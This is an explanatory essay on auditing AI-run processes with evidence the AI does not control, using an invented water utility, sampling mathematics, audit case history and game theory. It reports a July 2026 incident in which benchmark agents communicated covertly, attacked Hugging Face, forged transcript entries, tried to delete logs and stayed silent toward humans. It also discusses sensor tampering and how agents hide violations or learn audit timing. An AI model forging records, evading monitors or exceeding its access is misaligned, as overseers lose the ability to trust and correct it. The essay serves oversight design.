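# Checking AI-run processes with evidence the AI does not control

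## How AI systems come to write the evidence about their own work

In AI-mediated reporting, an AI system produces, selects, summarises or interprets the information that people see about a process. A language model does this when it writes the maintenance log of a plant that other models run, or when it summarises a thousand incident tickets in half a page for a manager. Managers have always depended on what their staff tell them, which is partly why audits, inspections and outside laboratories developed. They can depend even more on AI systems, because one system, or many copies of it, can do the work, keep the records and write every account of the work that anyone reads.

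Checking an AI system's account of its own work requires evidence that arrives by another route. An evidence channel is the whole route from an event, through sensors, records and readers, to the person who makes a decision. Ground truth is the actual state of the thing in question, or the best direct measurement of it. Checking a report means comparing it with ground truth, or at least with something closer to ground truth than the report is.

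### From event to decision

An invented water company, the example utility, uses AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) to run its pumps and chlorine dosing. The agents also write 1,000,000 operating records a year, or about 2,740 a day. At 03:10 one morning a dosing pump stalls, and for forty minutes the water leaving one treatment works has too little chlorine.

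A probe in the outlet pipe responds with a weaker current, and a controller converts the current into a concentration. No AI writes this number, but an agent may control the calibration settings for the conversion and decide how often the controller takes a reading. The reading then goes into the raw record, which is the first record of the event but can still be false. An agent writes this record if it polls the probe and enters the reading itself, but not if the controller saves the reading to its own memory.

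The readings then go into a database, where an agent merges duplicates and discards faulty values. If the agent classes forty minutes of low chlorine readings as a probe fault, it removes them from every later query. The utility's engineers would usually approve of the rule it applies. If the readings survive that step, the agent that writes the daily summary may report that chlorine was within limits for 97.2% of the day. This is true, since forty minutes is 2.8% of a day, but it doesn't alarm anyone who reads it. A model then picks the twenty lines that fit on the dashboard, which are under 1% of the day's records. The duty manager reads those lines at eight o'clock, and if something puzzles her, she types a question and a model answers it.

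An AI system can alter a reading's value at calibration or any later step, and it can omit the reading at any step after calibration. Selection matters most in the summary and the dashboard, where it can mislead without any false statement. Comparing two records reveals only the faults introduced between them. An auditor who checks the dashboard against the database will catch a misleading summary but miss the readings that an agent threw out as faulty. To find those, she has to check the controller's memory, and to find a bad calibration she needs a second instrument.

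### Three causes of a false report

Sometimes the AI system simply makes mistakes. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There was so much material that they had other AI agents read and analyze most of it. One of these analysts left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous label, but the analyst never said plainly that this was deceptive. The investigators had no specific evidence that the analyst had softened the account on purpose, though they could not rule out deliberate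 distortion somewhere in the analysis.

Honest errors do not depend on who is checking or when, so ordinary checks work against them. A checker can draw records at random, repeat the measurements, and compare the results with the records. Announcing the check in advance does little harm, and a second AI reader helps as long as it does not make the same mistakes.

Optimising for the reported measure is harder to see, because every record may be accurate. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, cites the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that people who know how others assess them start to work for the measure and lose sight of its purpose. The essay gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance during the test. The essay adds that an AI model can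 adapt to test conditions without an engineer telling it to.

Suppose the example utility scores its agents on the share of scheduled outlet readings that fall within limits. An agent could raise its score by dosing well just before each reading and saving chlorine in between. An auditor who compared the database with the controller's memory would find that they matched perfectly. To detect the problem, the auditor would need to measure what the score stands for, such as the chlorine at a customer's tap, at an unscheduled hour. The essay argues that all measures decay under enough pressure, so it recommends a standing review of whether each one still tracks its purpose. Its evidence comes largely from public benchmarks whose questions leaked into training data, so it supports the claim better for benchmarks than for measures such as chlorine readings.

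Deliberate concealment means making or changing a record so that a reader will not learn what happened. A water company can leave open whether a model can intend anything. The practical problem is that the agents fit the false record to the check. If they can edit the database and know that auditors sample from it, even a random sample only compares some of the agents' entries with others. To guard against concealment, the utility needs copies that leave the agents' reach as soon as an event happens, instruments on separate wiring, and unannounced human inspections. These measures also catch honest errors, but they cost more, so it helps to know whether a false record comes from error or concealment.

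One false record is seldom enough to show why an agent wrote it. The agent that classed the low readings as a probe fault may have misjudged them, learned that faults do not count against its score, or been covering for the stalled pump. A pattern across many records is better evidence. An agent that is misjudging readings will discard some that would have raised its score as well as some that would have lowered it. If nearly all the discarded readings would have lowered the score, optimisation is the more likely explanation. If the discarding stops whenever an inspection is due, concealment is more likely.

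### Where the worry comes from

*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a 2021 piece of fiction by Paul Christiano, describes how every instrument might keep reporting success while conditions get worse. Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In the story, machine-learning systems take over factories, finance and defence, and people soon judge the work by its results because they cannot judge the work itself. Early failures are crude. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications coming out of it.

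People respond to these failures with sensible fixes. They penalise figures that later audits correct, bring in satellites, audit the auditors, and install so many cameras that a hundred others can see any attempt to tamper with one. These fixes work for a long time, but machines build the new sensors and communication lines, and eventually nobody can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another model. The detection system finally fails "in a way that leaves no trace on any of our reports".

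Christiano offered this as an unlikely case. In his story, alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he put it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also noted that an AI system with other aims might ignore the sensors, since it would only have to stop people from fixing the problem. Whether or not the catastrophe happens, more sensors help while people understand them and can think of new ones, but they help less once the process under inspection also designs, installs and reads them.

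Later that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, turned the worry into a technical problem. In this problem, engineers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for actions whose predicted result looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may contain information that something is wrong even though the predicted picture looks fine. The problem is how to get that information out.

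The standard example is a diamond in a vault. *Consider trying the ELK contest* describes, in plain language, an AI system that operates the traps protecting the diamond. People check on the diamond through cameras, which either a robber or the AI might tamper with. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* states the aim as distinguishing cases where the diamond will "actually" remain in the vault from cases where it will only appear to.

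Asking the model whether the diamond is still there is not enough to find out. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains why with two imaginary reporters. A "human simulator" answers as a person watching the cameras would, while a "direct translator" answers from what the prediction model has inferred about the vault. If the cameras show the diamond and it is there, both answer "yes". Their answers differ only when the cameras show a diamond but the pedestal is empty. A human grader who relies on the same cameras would then mark the direct translator's truthful "no" as a mistake.

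The Alignment Research Center looked for a solution inside the model. Opening the vault is a check from outside, and it requires no theory of what the model knows. But nobody can open every vault every hour, and in Christiano's story the inspectors who take a factory apart find only machinery they cannot understand.

### What the agents did to their records in July 2026

Both of those works are thought experiments, but the Hugging Face incident provided real evidence on the question. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can break into a target program through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI reported in August that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main message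 board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They had also inferred from the benchmark's published paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, the step-by-step records of each agent's actions, and reject any answer reached by a shortcut. OpenAI had not switched on such a check. By a strict reading, at least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts; looser criteria put the figure at around 50%.

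Some of them partly succeeded. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, the investigators found entries showing results that the recorded command had not produced. All of these were small tests and easy to spot. But the automated search missed some known cases, and a more skilful forgery would be harder to find. Many agents also tried to remove existing entries. The investigators saw no such attempt succeed up to 13 July, the end of the period they were assigned to review, but they could not rule it out. Agents broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure in the following week.

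OpenAI wrote in its report of the same day that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the 7%, but OpenAI may have meant changes made to a log after results were recorded, whereas the investigators counted results that were already false when they were recorded.

The two accounts roughly agree on whether the agents were hiding from people. Whenever Wijk and colleagues found agents reasoning about altering transcripts, the agents were targeting the scorer. The strongest signs of an effort to mislead humans were harmless-sounding labels on malicious material sent to Hugging Face. OpenAI found "little evidence" of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The company did not respond when asked whether that meant there had been some attempts, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages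 in Hugging Face hack*.

The agents kept people uninformed more by staying silent than by forging records. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents whose reasoning touched on alerting a human, and none of them alerted one. Two of OpenAI's warnings before the attack came from side effects that no agent had reported: a network-scanning alarm on 27 June and a server that collapsed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. The tests used a research model without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get, so the percentages do not apply to a water company, but the behaviour is still a reason to ask where a company's records come from.

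### Five tests of an evidence channel

The same five questions apply to a paper ballot, a satellite image or a bottle of river water.

1. Does its path avoid the AI? Every step counts, including the choice of where to measure. A technician with a handheld meter gives the example utility an independent reading, but if an agent plans her route, the agent has chosen which taps she tests.

2. Can the AI predict when someone will use it? OpenAI's agents put great effort into the transcript check that they expected. They showed no interest in manipulating their chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI also kept, and much of what the investigators learned came from there.

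3. Who holds the record? Several agents edited log files inside their own workspaces, which changed nothing in the transcripts that OpenAI stored elsewhere. The message board was less safe. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and by the 19th agents had administrator rights on the cluster that ran it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy, but could not exclude it.

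4. What would forging it cost? An agent with write access can change one number in a database for next to nothing, and a million numbers for little more. To fake a sealed water sample someone has to be there with a bottle, every time. Some of OpenAI's agents apparently crashed their own runs while they experimented with false entries, but once a method worked they posted it on the message board and others copied it. With digital records the first forger may bear most of the cost.

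5. Can a person read it unaided? Anyone can compare a chlorine test strip with a colour chart. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and no team could have read them all in the six days that the investigators had on site. A record like that brings an AI system back in at the last step, and it may be the same one. The investigators' analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

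## Drawing a random sample of raw records

Nobody can read all of the example utility's million records, but an auditor can read a few hundred and draw conclusions about the rest. This works only if she picks the records at random and compares each one with evidence that the agents did not write. Most of the method comes from financial auditors, who have dealt with both requirements for about a century.

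### The steps of an audit

The auditor first writes down what counts as a false record. A chlorine entry might count as false if it differs from the controller's stored value by more than 0.05 milligrams per litre, if its time is off by more than two minutes, or if the controller holds no such reading. She does this before she sees any records, because afterwards someone will have an innocent explanation for almost every discrepancy.

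Next she fixes the sampling frame, the list from which she will draw. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), defines a population as both the data an auditor samples from and the data the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. At the utility these can differ. If she wants to know about a year of chlorine readings but samples from the database, her list will lack any readings that an agent threw out. It may lack other readings too if an agent ran the query that produced it.

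The utility then commits the records, either by storing a fixed copy where the agents cannot write or by publishing a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if any record changes. It has to do this before the draw, because agents that learn the selection while they can still edit the records need to correct only the selected ones to pass the check.

To draw a sample, the auditor can number the records from 000000 to 999999 and roll a ten-sided die six times for each selection. She rolls it herself and keeps the results secret until she retrieves the records. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, requires in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that every item have an opportunity to be selected. The board also accepts haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without any system. A haphazard sample may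 be representative, but nobody can calculate the chance of a given record being picked, so the formulas below do not apply to it.

For each selected record she retrieves the original, such as the reading in the controller's memory or a delivery note with the driver's signature. Some originals will be missing. The PCAOB tells auditors to ask whether their conclusion would change if they counted the missing items as misstated, and to look for other evidence if it would. At the utility, counting every record with a missing original as false from the start is safer, because an agent could otherwise hide a false record by losing the original.

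After comparing the records with their originals, she projects the result to the whole file. In the board's example, an auditor takes every twentieth item from a list of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatement in those 50 items, so she projects $60,000 for the whole list. If the utility's auditor finds 6 false records among 299, she projects 2%, or about 20,000 in the million. Because she found so few, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 7,000 to 43,000 false records.

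### How many records to draw

Let f be the share of records that are false. A single random draw misses them with probability 1 − f, and n draws all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The detection probability, the chance of finding at least one false record, is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the records are false, a random sample needs n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − f) records, rounded up, to have probability D of including at least one false record. For a 95% chance, the sample needs 299 records if 1% are false and about 3,000 if 0.1% are false. When f is small, n for a 95% chance is about 3/f, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − f) is close to −f.

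| Share of records that are false | Draws for 95% detection | Draws for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Finding no false records in 299 draws does not show that every record is true. If nearly 10,000 of the million records were false, about one audit in twenty would still find none of them. The auditor can stop early when the first records look good only if she uses a sequential test, like those election auditors have developed.

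The formula doesn't include the number of records in the file because it assumes she can draw the same record more than once. If she never repeats a record, she needs slightly fewer draws, because each true record she sets aside makes false ones slightly more common among the rest. If 1% of the records are false, a 95% chance of finding at least one of them takes 258 draws without repeats from a file of 1,000 records, 294 from 10,000, and 299 from either a million or a billion.

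The chance that a sample of a given size includes a false record depends on the share of records that are false, and a few false records in a very large file are a tiny share. Suppose the agents falsify only ten records, all about the stalled dosing pump. In a file of 1,000, that is 1%, and a sample of 258 would probably include one. In a file of 1,000,000, a sample of 299 has only about a 299 × 10 / 1,000,000, or 0.3%, chance of including one. For a 95% chance, she would have to read about 259,000 records. An agent that adds a great many true but trivial entries around a few lies therefore makes the lies much harder to find by simple random sampling.

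All of this assumes that the auditor recognises a false record when she reads it. The PCAOB treats failure to do so as part of nonsampling risk, which remains even if she examines every record. If she recognises only a share s of the false records she reads, the f in the formula becomes s × f. At 80% recognition, she needs 373 draws instead of 299. If her comparison cannot expose the falsehood, s is zero and no sample is large enough.

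### Rare but grave falsehoods

Stratified sampling divides the records into groups and draws separately from each. The PCAOB advises auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, and to sort the rest into groups of similar items. Suppose that in 2,000 of the utility's records a year, an agent overrules an alarm or classes a reading as a fault. She could read all 2,000 or draw a sample from them. If the ten false records are in this group, 299 draws from it have about an 80% chance of finding at least one, compared with 0.3% before.

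Sampling by group is weakest at the point where records are assigned to groups. If the agent decides what to label as a fault, it can label a serious event as routine and so put it in a group the auditor rarely samples. She should instead group records by facts that the agents do not write, such as the site, the hour or the alarms in the controller's own memory. She should also keep drawing some records from the routine group.

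A stratified sample deliberately over-represents some records, so she has to correct for that before projecting to the whole file. Each sampled record stands for N/n records, where N is the size of its group and n is the number drawn from it. Suppose she draws 200 of the 2,000 fault records and 200 of the 998,000 routine records, and finds 20 false fault records and one false routine record. Each sampled fault record stands for 10 records and each sampled routine record for 4,990, so she projects 200 + 4,990 = 5,190 false records, or about 0.5% of the file. Without the correction, she would have estimated about 5%, because 21 of the 400 sampled records were false. A single routine record accounts for 4,990 of the 5,190 projected false records, which is a good reason to draw more routine records.

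Monetary-unit sampling gives records with larger amounts a larger chance of selection. The auditor treats every dollar in the file as a separate unit, draws dollars at random, and examines the record that contains each dollar drawn. A $20,000 invoice is a hundred times as likely to come up as a $200 invoice. The same detection formula applies, but f is now the share of the money that is false.

Suppose the utility's agents process 40,000 invoices worth $20 million in total, and ten false ones add up to $200,000. A random sample of 299 invoices has about a 7% chance of including a false one, because false invoices are 0.025% of the total number. If the utility instead picks 299 dollars at random and checks the invoices they belong to, the chance rises to 95%, because false invoices are 1% of the money. The utility can also sample by litres of water or by the number of people a treatment works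 supplies. But this method can fail badly against understatement, because an agent that records a $20,000 debt as $200 makes it a hundred times less likely to be sampled, and a debt the agent leaves out cannot be sampled at all.

### Testing for existence and for omission

To test whether the items in a report exist, an auditor samples items from the report and traces each one to its source. The PCAOB warns that sampling recorded items will not reveal omitted ones, so to test for omissions she samples from the source and looks for each item in the report. The PCAOB's standard suggests starting from shipping documents to find unrecorded sales, and from later cash payments to find unrecorded debts.

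An auditor who works from the utility's database queries could check every entry against the controller and never learn of the forty minutes of low chlorine that an agent discarded as a probe fault. She has to start from the controller's memory instead. At one reading a minute, it holds 525,600 readings a year, and 299 random draws have only about a 2% chance of hitting those forty minutes. Comparing totals works much better here. If the controller holds 525,600 readings and the query returns 525,560, forty are missing. An agent could add forty invented readings to make the totals agree, but those would fail a check against the controller. The auditor therefore needs to test from the controller to the query results and back, and she needs a source that contains what the report omits. If an agent had set the controller to take no readings that night, neither test would find the low chlorine.

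### McKesson and Robbins

Comparing documents with other documents failed to catch a large fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company. The fraud came to light in 1938. According to the American Institute of Accountants (1939), the company reported about $70 million in inventories and customers' debts at the end of 1937, of which about $19 million did not exist. The president, who called himself F. Donald Coster, had allegedly planned the fraud with three of his brothers, who also used assumed names.

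The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968) reprint the conclusions. The company pretended that it bought drugs from five Canadian suppliers, that the suppliers stored them, that a sales agent shipped them to foreign customers, and that a Montreal bank handled the payments. All seven firms were either fictitious or fronts for Coster. The foreign customers were real but had done no such business with the company. Invoices and payment advices on the firms' printed forms supported every step.

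The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., checked the entries against invoices, shipping advices and later payments, and everything agreed because the same people had forged all of it. The firm spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit, but according to the SEC, about 97% of that time went to other parts of the business, mostly wholesale houses. That would leave roughly 630 hours for the two units with the fraud. Nobody wrote to the customers to ask what they owed. Coster had asked the auditors not to, and Baxter (1999), in *McKesson & Robbins*, traces that concession to 1924, when the firm took on the audit and agreed not to inspect the inventory or write to debtors.

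Some argued that only an audit of every transaction would have exposed the fraud. The commission replied that such an audit would have covered "a larger volume of the same kinds of fictitious documents". In the formula, s was close to zero, so a larger n would have helped little. Price, Waterhouse argued that no practical system can stop a chief executive who conspires with key employees, and that such cases are too rare to justify the cost of much more auditing. The commission thought that alert auditors should still have caught an overstatement this large. It wanted auditors to go beyond the books by inspecting the goods or asking outsiders, though it did not reject sampling.

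The profession had already changed its rules. *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (American Institute of Accountants, 1948) includes the rules of October 1939, under which auditors should attend the inventory count and confirm debts directly with the debtors, "wherever practicable and reasonable". For goods in an outside warehouse, written confirmation from the warehouse was enough unless the amount was significant, in which case the auditor had to inquire further. That exception mattered because Price, Waterhouse had received confirmations of the Canadian stock by mail, directly at its own offices, and the suppliers' letters were also forged.

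The current US rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The auditor chooses which items to confirm, sends the requests to the outside party herself and receives the replies directly. For cash held by others and money that customers owe, she must either do this or get the evidence directly from an outside source's records. According to the Federal Register (2023), the requirement for cash was new. If past experience shows that customers will not reply, she can use other evidence for what they owe.

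Several details of the standard matter when an AI system handles a company's mail. A blank form, on which the outsider fills in the balance, can be better evidence than a form that already states the amount, though fewer people return it. A request that asks for a reply only if the outsider disagrees is not enough by itself, because silence could also mean that nobody received it. The auditor should be suspicious of a reply from an address other than the one she wrote to. She may use an electronic intermediary only if the company cannot override the intermediary's controls.

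These rules protect communication between the auditor and the outside party, but they cannot ensure that the outside party is genuine. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors to check that the other party is knowledgeable and to consider its objectivity. If the utility's auditor wants to confirm a chlorine delivery, she should find the supplier's address in a public register instead of taking it from the agents' contact list. When a customer does not reply, the auditor may look for later payments instead, but this check can also fail because forged records can include many such payments, as McKesson's did.

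### Real numbers from the wrong place

Every document in the McKesson case supported the same false account. A report can also mislead by attributing a genuine number to the wrong thing. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in research papers by AI agents. They used a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems and submitted a paper on each, with all their working files. A language model judged each of the 135 submissions four times, and only 21 passed its integrity check.

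The researchers went through all 540 judgments and found that most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work, not invented results. The paper did not match the code in 52% of the relevant checks, while checks for hard-coded values failed only 1% of the time. In a typical case, a paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Another 47 were in the agent's files only as something else, and 6 seemed to have no source there. One paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier in a quantum-computing result, but the only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that a step took. Other papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or reported the baseline's score as the new method's.

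The researchers stratified the sample, drawing about 40% of the numbers from those certified by an automatic checker they had built, so that they could measure how often the checker was right. In the raw sample, 89% of the unsupported numbers came from the wrong source. After the researchers weighted each number by N/n, as above, the figure was 81%.

This makes it nearly useless to check automatically whether a number appears somewhere in the files. A program that did only this accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. At the utility, a search for "0.52" among a million records would almost certainly succeed, whatever the chlorine level had been, so the auditor has to look up the record for the particular site, instrument and minute.

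The researchers' checker similarly finds every entry that matches the number, then scores how many words the entry's label and file path share with the sentence or table cell in the paper. It repeats this with up to ten slightly different numbers as decoys. On the strict setting, it certifies the original number only if its score is high enough and beats every decoy's. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 (92%) were traceable, with a 95% interval of 84% to 97%. A language model given the same evidence recognised far more of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the checker's 7.

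The checker's refusals are much less informative. In the two samples, people could trace an estimated 57% and 72% of the numbers that it had not certified. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore recommend sending those numbers to a human reviewer without presuming them false. Human labelling was also inconsistent. When one of the researchers relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, only 75% came out the same. Both labellers belonged to the research team, and all the papers came from one benchmark, so the 81% may not hold for other agents or other kinds of report.

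The larger difficulty for an auditor is that the agents wrote the result files as well as the papers. An agent that saved an invented result under a clear label would probably pass the check. Some of OpenAI's agents did record false results during the Hugging Face incident. Someone has to rerun the experiment to find out whether a saved result is true.

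## How the prospect of an audit changes behaviour

An auditor who checks records at random is estimating how many are false. If the agents know about her audits, the audits may also change how many records they falsify. This knowledge won't change the number of honest errors, but it might change optimisation and concealment, since both depend on what an agent stands to gain or lose.

### The inspection game

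The simplest model of this is the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to inspect. Let g be the gain from a violation, a the probability of an audit, d the probability that the audit detects the violation, and P the penalty, including any gain the violator has to hand back. The violation stops paying when

a × d × P > g

Suppose the example utility audits 5% of its agents' records, an audit detects 90% of the false records it examines, and the penalty is 30 times the gain from falsifying, g. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.9 × 30g = 1.35g, which exceeds the gain and is enough to deter the agents. If they can hide the falsehood without reducing their gain, and audits then detect only half of the false records examined, the expected penalty falls to 0.75g, which is less than the gain. To deter them, the utility would then have to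 audit more than 6.7% of the records or raise the penalty above 40g.

Because the three factors multiply, one can make up for another. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that inspections can be rare if the penalty is large enough, which saves money because employing inspectors costs more than threatening a larger penalty. Actual penalties vary widely relative to the gain from cheating. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives two examples. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, so if the whole turnover is gain, the chance of catching them has to exceed 10% to deter them, even at the highest fine. Virginia charges toll evaders the unpaid toll plus up to $100. On a $5 toll, the maximum charge is 21 times the gain, so a 5% chance of catching them is enough.

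The inspector's choices can also undo the deterrence. Suppose an audit costs $200 and catching a false record is worth $10,000 to the utility. At 90% detection, an audit pays for itself only when more than about 2.2% of the records are false. A manager who judged audits by what they found would cancel them once the agents behaved, and agents that noticed would have no reason to keep behaving. To avoid this, the utility has to commit to an audit rate and maintain it through long stretches when audits find nothing.

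*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) builds its model around such a commitment, using the example of a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. The hospital fixes the probability of an audit and the punishment. The employee learns both, then chooses the violation that benefits them most, or none if no violation would benefit them. The hospital does better this way than if neither side could commit. Harsh punishment also harms the hospital, because frightened employees work less well, so the heaviest penalty is not always the best one.

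A single audit rate for everything is wasteful because a violator can choose among targets. Suppose one kind of false entry is worth g to an agent and another is worth 5g. With a 30g penalty and 90% detection, the utility needs to audit just over 3.7% of the first kind and 18.5% of the second to deter both. Auditing 5% of each would deter only the first kind.

### Road builders and mayors

Economists have tested how the prospect of an audit affects people who handle public money. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads under a national development programme. The government's audit agency normally examined about 4% of such projects. Officials in a randomly selected group of villages learned before construction began that the agency would certainly audit their project and present the results at an open village meeting.

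Olken needed a measure of theft that did not depend on the villages' accounts or the auditors, so he sent a separate team. Engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel had gone into them. They also built short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost without theft. Surveyors asked suppliers about local prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared what each road should have cost with what the village reported spending.

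About 28% of the reported spending was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, and about 19% in villages that expected a certain audit. Expecting a certain audit cut the missing money by nearly a third, but most of the loss remained. In the terms of the inspection game, detection and penalties have to explain the remaining loss. The government's auditors mostly found procedural faults, which are seldom much use to a prosecutor. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which is harder to identify as wrongdoing from the accounts than missing gravel. Encouraging more villagers to attend the meetings where officials accounted for the money did little on average to reduce the losses.

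From 2003, Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. Because the lottery picked some municipalities more than once, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare those that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Chance alone determined which group a municipality was in. An earlier audit reduced corruption by 8% and raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%. The researchers attribute most of the reduction to mayors' fear of legal trouble, and a smaller part to their fear of voters.

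The 8% measures how much an actual visit adds to the threat of one. It does not measure the effect of the whole lottery, because mayors in both groups knew it might pick them. The outcome measure is also less reliable than Olken's. The researchers counted irregularities that auditors had found, so the count would also fall if mayors had learned to hide them better, whereas Olken's engineers would have found missing gravel however good the receipts were.

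### Why more auditing can bring more concealment

In the basic inspection game, the probability that an audit detects a violation does not depend on the audit rate. The economists Gans and Holden (2026) drop that assumption in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* Their agent chooses whether to do something unauthorised and how hard to try to hide it, for instance by rewriting a command history or routing a step through a part of the system that keeps poorer logs. More auditing makes violations less attractive, so some agents stop, but it gives those that continue more reason to hide what they do.

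Raising the audit rate can backfire by making concealment worthwhile. Suppose the penalty is still 30g and an agent can spend 0.2g on concealment that cuts detection from 90% to 50%. At audit rate a, concealment lowers the expected penalty by a × 0.4 × 30g, which exceeds the 0.2g spent once a passes about 1.7%.

| Audit rate | Does a violator conceal? | Chance of catching the violation | Violator's expected loss | Does violating pay? |
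|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | No | 1.35% | 0.41g | Yes |
| 2% | Yes | 1.00% | 0.50g | Yes |
| 5% | Yes | 2.50% | 0.95g | Yes |
| 6% | Yes | 3.00% | 1.10g | No |

From the first row to the second, the utility does a third more auditing, but its chance of catching the violation falls by about a quarter. A manager who saw fewer violations detected could easily conclude that the agents were behaving better. Gans and Holden also show that the harm an agent does to outsiders by continuing to commit violations can rise as auditing increases.

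They derive the audit rate that would stop every kind of violation. For each kind, they divide the gain, net of concealment costs, by the probability that an audit would still detect the violation. In the example, this gives g/0.9, or 1.11g, for an open violation and 0.8g/0.5, or 1.6g, for a concealed one. The required rate is the larger figure divided by the penalty, here 1.6g/30g, or 5.3%. With a penalty of 1,000g, it would be 0.16%, or about one record in 625.

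This calculation fails when an agent gains more from the violation than it loses by erasing all the evidence. The detection probability is then zero, the ratio is infinite, and no audit rate or penalty will deter every agent. Gans and Holden's result differs from that of Das and colleagues, who prove that a heavier penalty can only help the auditor. In Das and colleagues' model, an audit always exposes a false report, so a heavier penalty has no side effects. When agents can hide evidence, a heavier penalty also gives those that still commit violations a stronger reason to hide it.

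Rare random audits can therefore deter every type of agent in Gans and Holden's model under three conditions. Evidence of the violation must survive attempts to conceal it, which depends largely on where the logs are kept. The agent must be unable to learn, before it acts, which actions the auditor will check. And it must be possible to impose a penalty greater than the loss of the reward for the task.

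According to the two economists, the last condition failed in the Hugging Face incident. The agents expected disqualification at worst, which meant losing the credit for a task that many of them could not solve anyway. Giving up earned no credit either. If an unauthorised attempt has a 60% chance of producing the answer and a 30% chance of disqualification, its expected value is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of the task's credit. Only certain detection would reduce that to zero, the same as giving up. If stopping earned partial credit, anything above 0.42 would make it the better choice in this example.

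Some agents believed that OpenAI's scorer had already disqualified them, so they had nothing more to lose by continuing. A separate penalty for continuing after a breach could give such agents a reason to stop, if they could not easily continue without leaving traces. The timing condition also failed, because OpenAI had fixed the scorer in advance and the agents could benefit from learning how it worked. But the main evidence survived the observed attempts to alter it.

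All of this is theory from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* notes that the paper does not test its proposed controls in a company's working systems. The model also assumes that someone acts on an audit's findings. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence when too few people are available to review flagged cases.

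### Keeping the draw secret

The utility can tell its agents that it audits 5% of records, but not which 5%. An agent that can find out at a cost r can falsify only the records that the auditor will skip, and gain (1 − a)g − r on average without risking the penalty. To make this unprofitable, the audit rate has to be at least 1 − r/g. If finding out costs a tenth of the gain, the auditor would have to check 90% of the records, and no increase in the penalty would lower that figure. Gans and Holden prove a more general version, and note that rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to agents finding out which records will be checked.

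If agents can tell which actions will be audited, those that behave well only when they expect a check will also make the estimated error rate too low, because they will make fewer errors in the audited sample than elsewhere. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) examines how this information might leak from a system that audits AI agents while they work. The most obvious way is through a visible notice. A silent audit can also slow the system slightly, and an agent that reads the timestamps on its tools' output could detect the delay. Auditing a larger share of actions does not fix the problem.

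The safest remedy is to draw the audit sample after the agent has acted, as the utility's auditor does and as Brazil did when it audited money that mayors had already spent. Some checks, however, must happen before the action. If a person has to approve an unusual chlorine dose before the pump runs, the system must decide while the agent is still working whether to ask her, and that decision must be protected from leaks.

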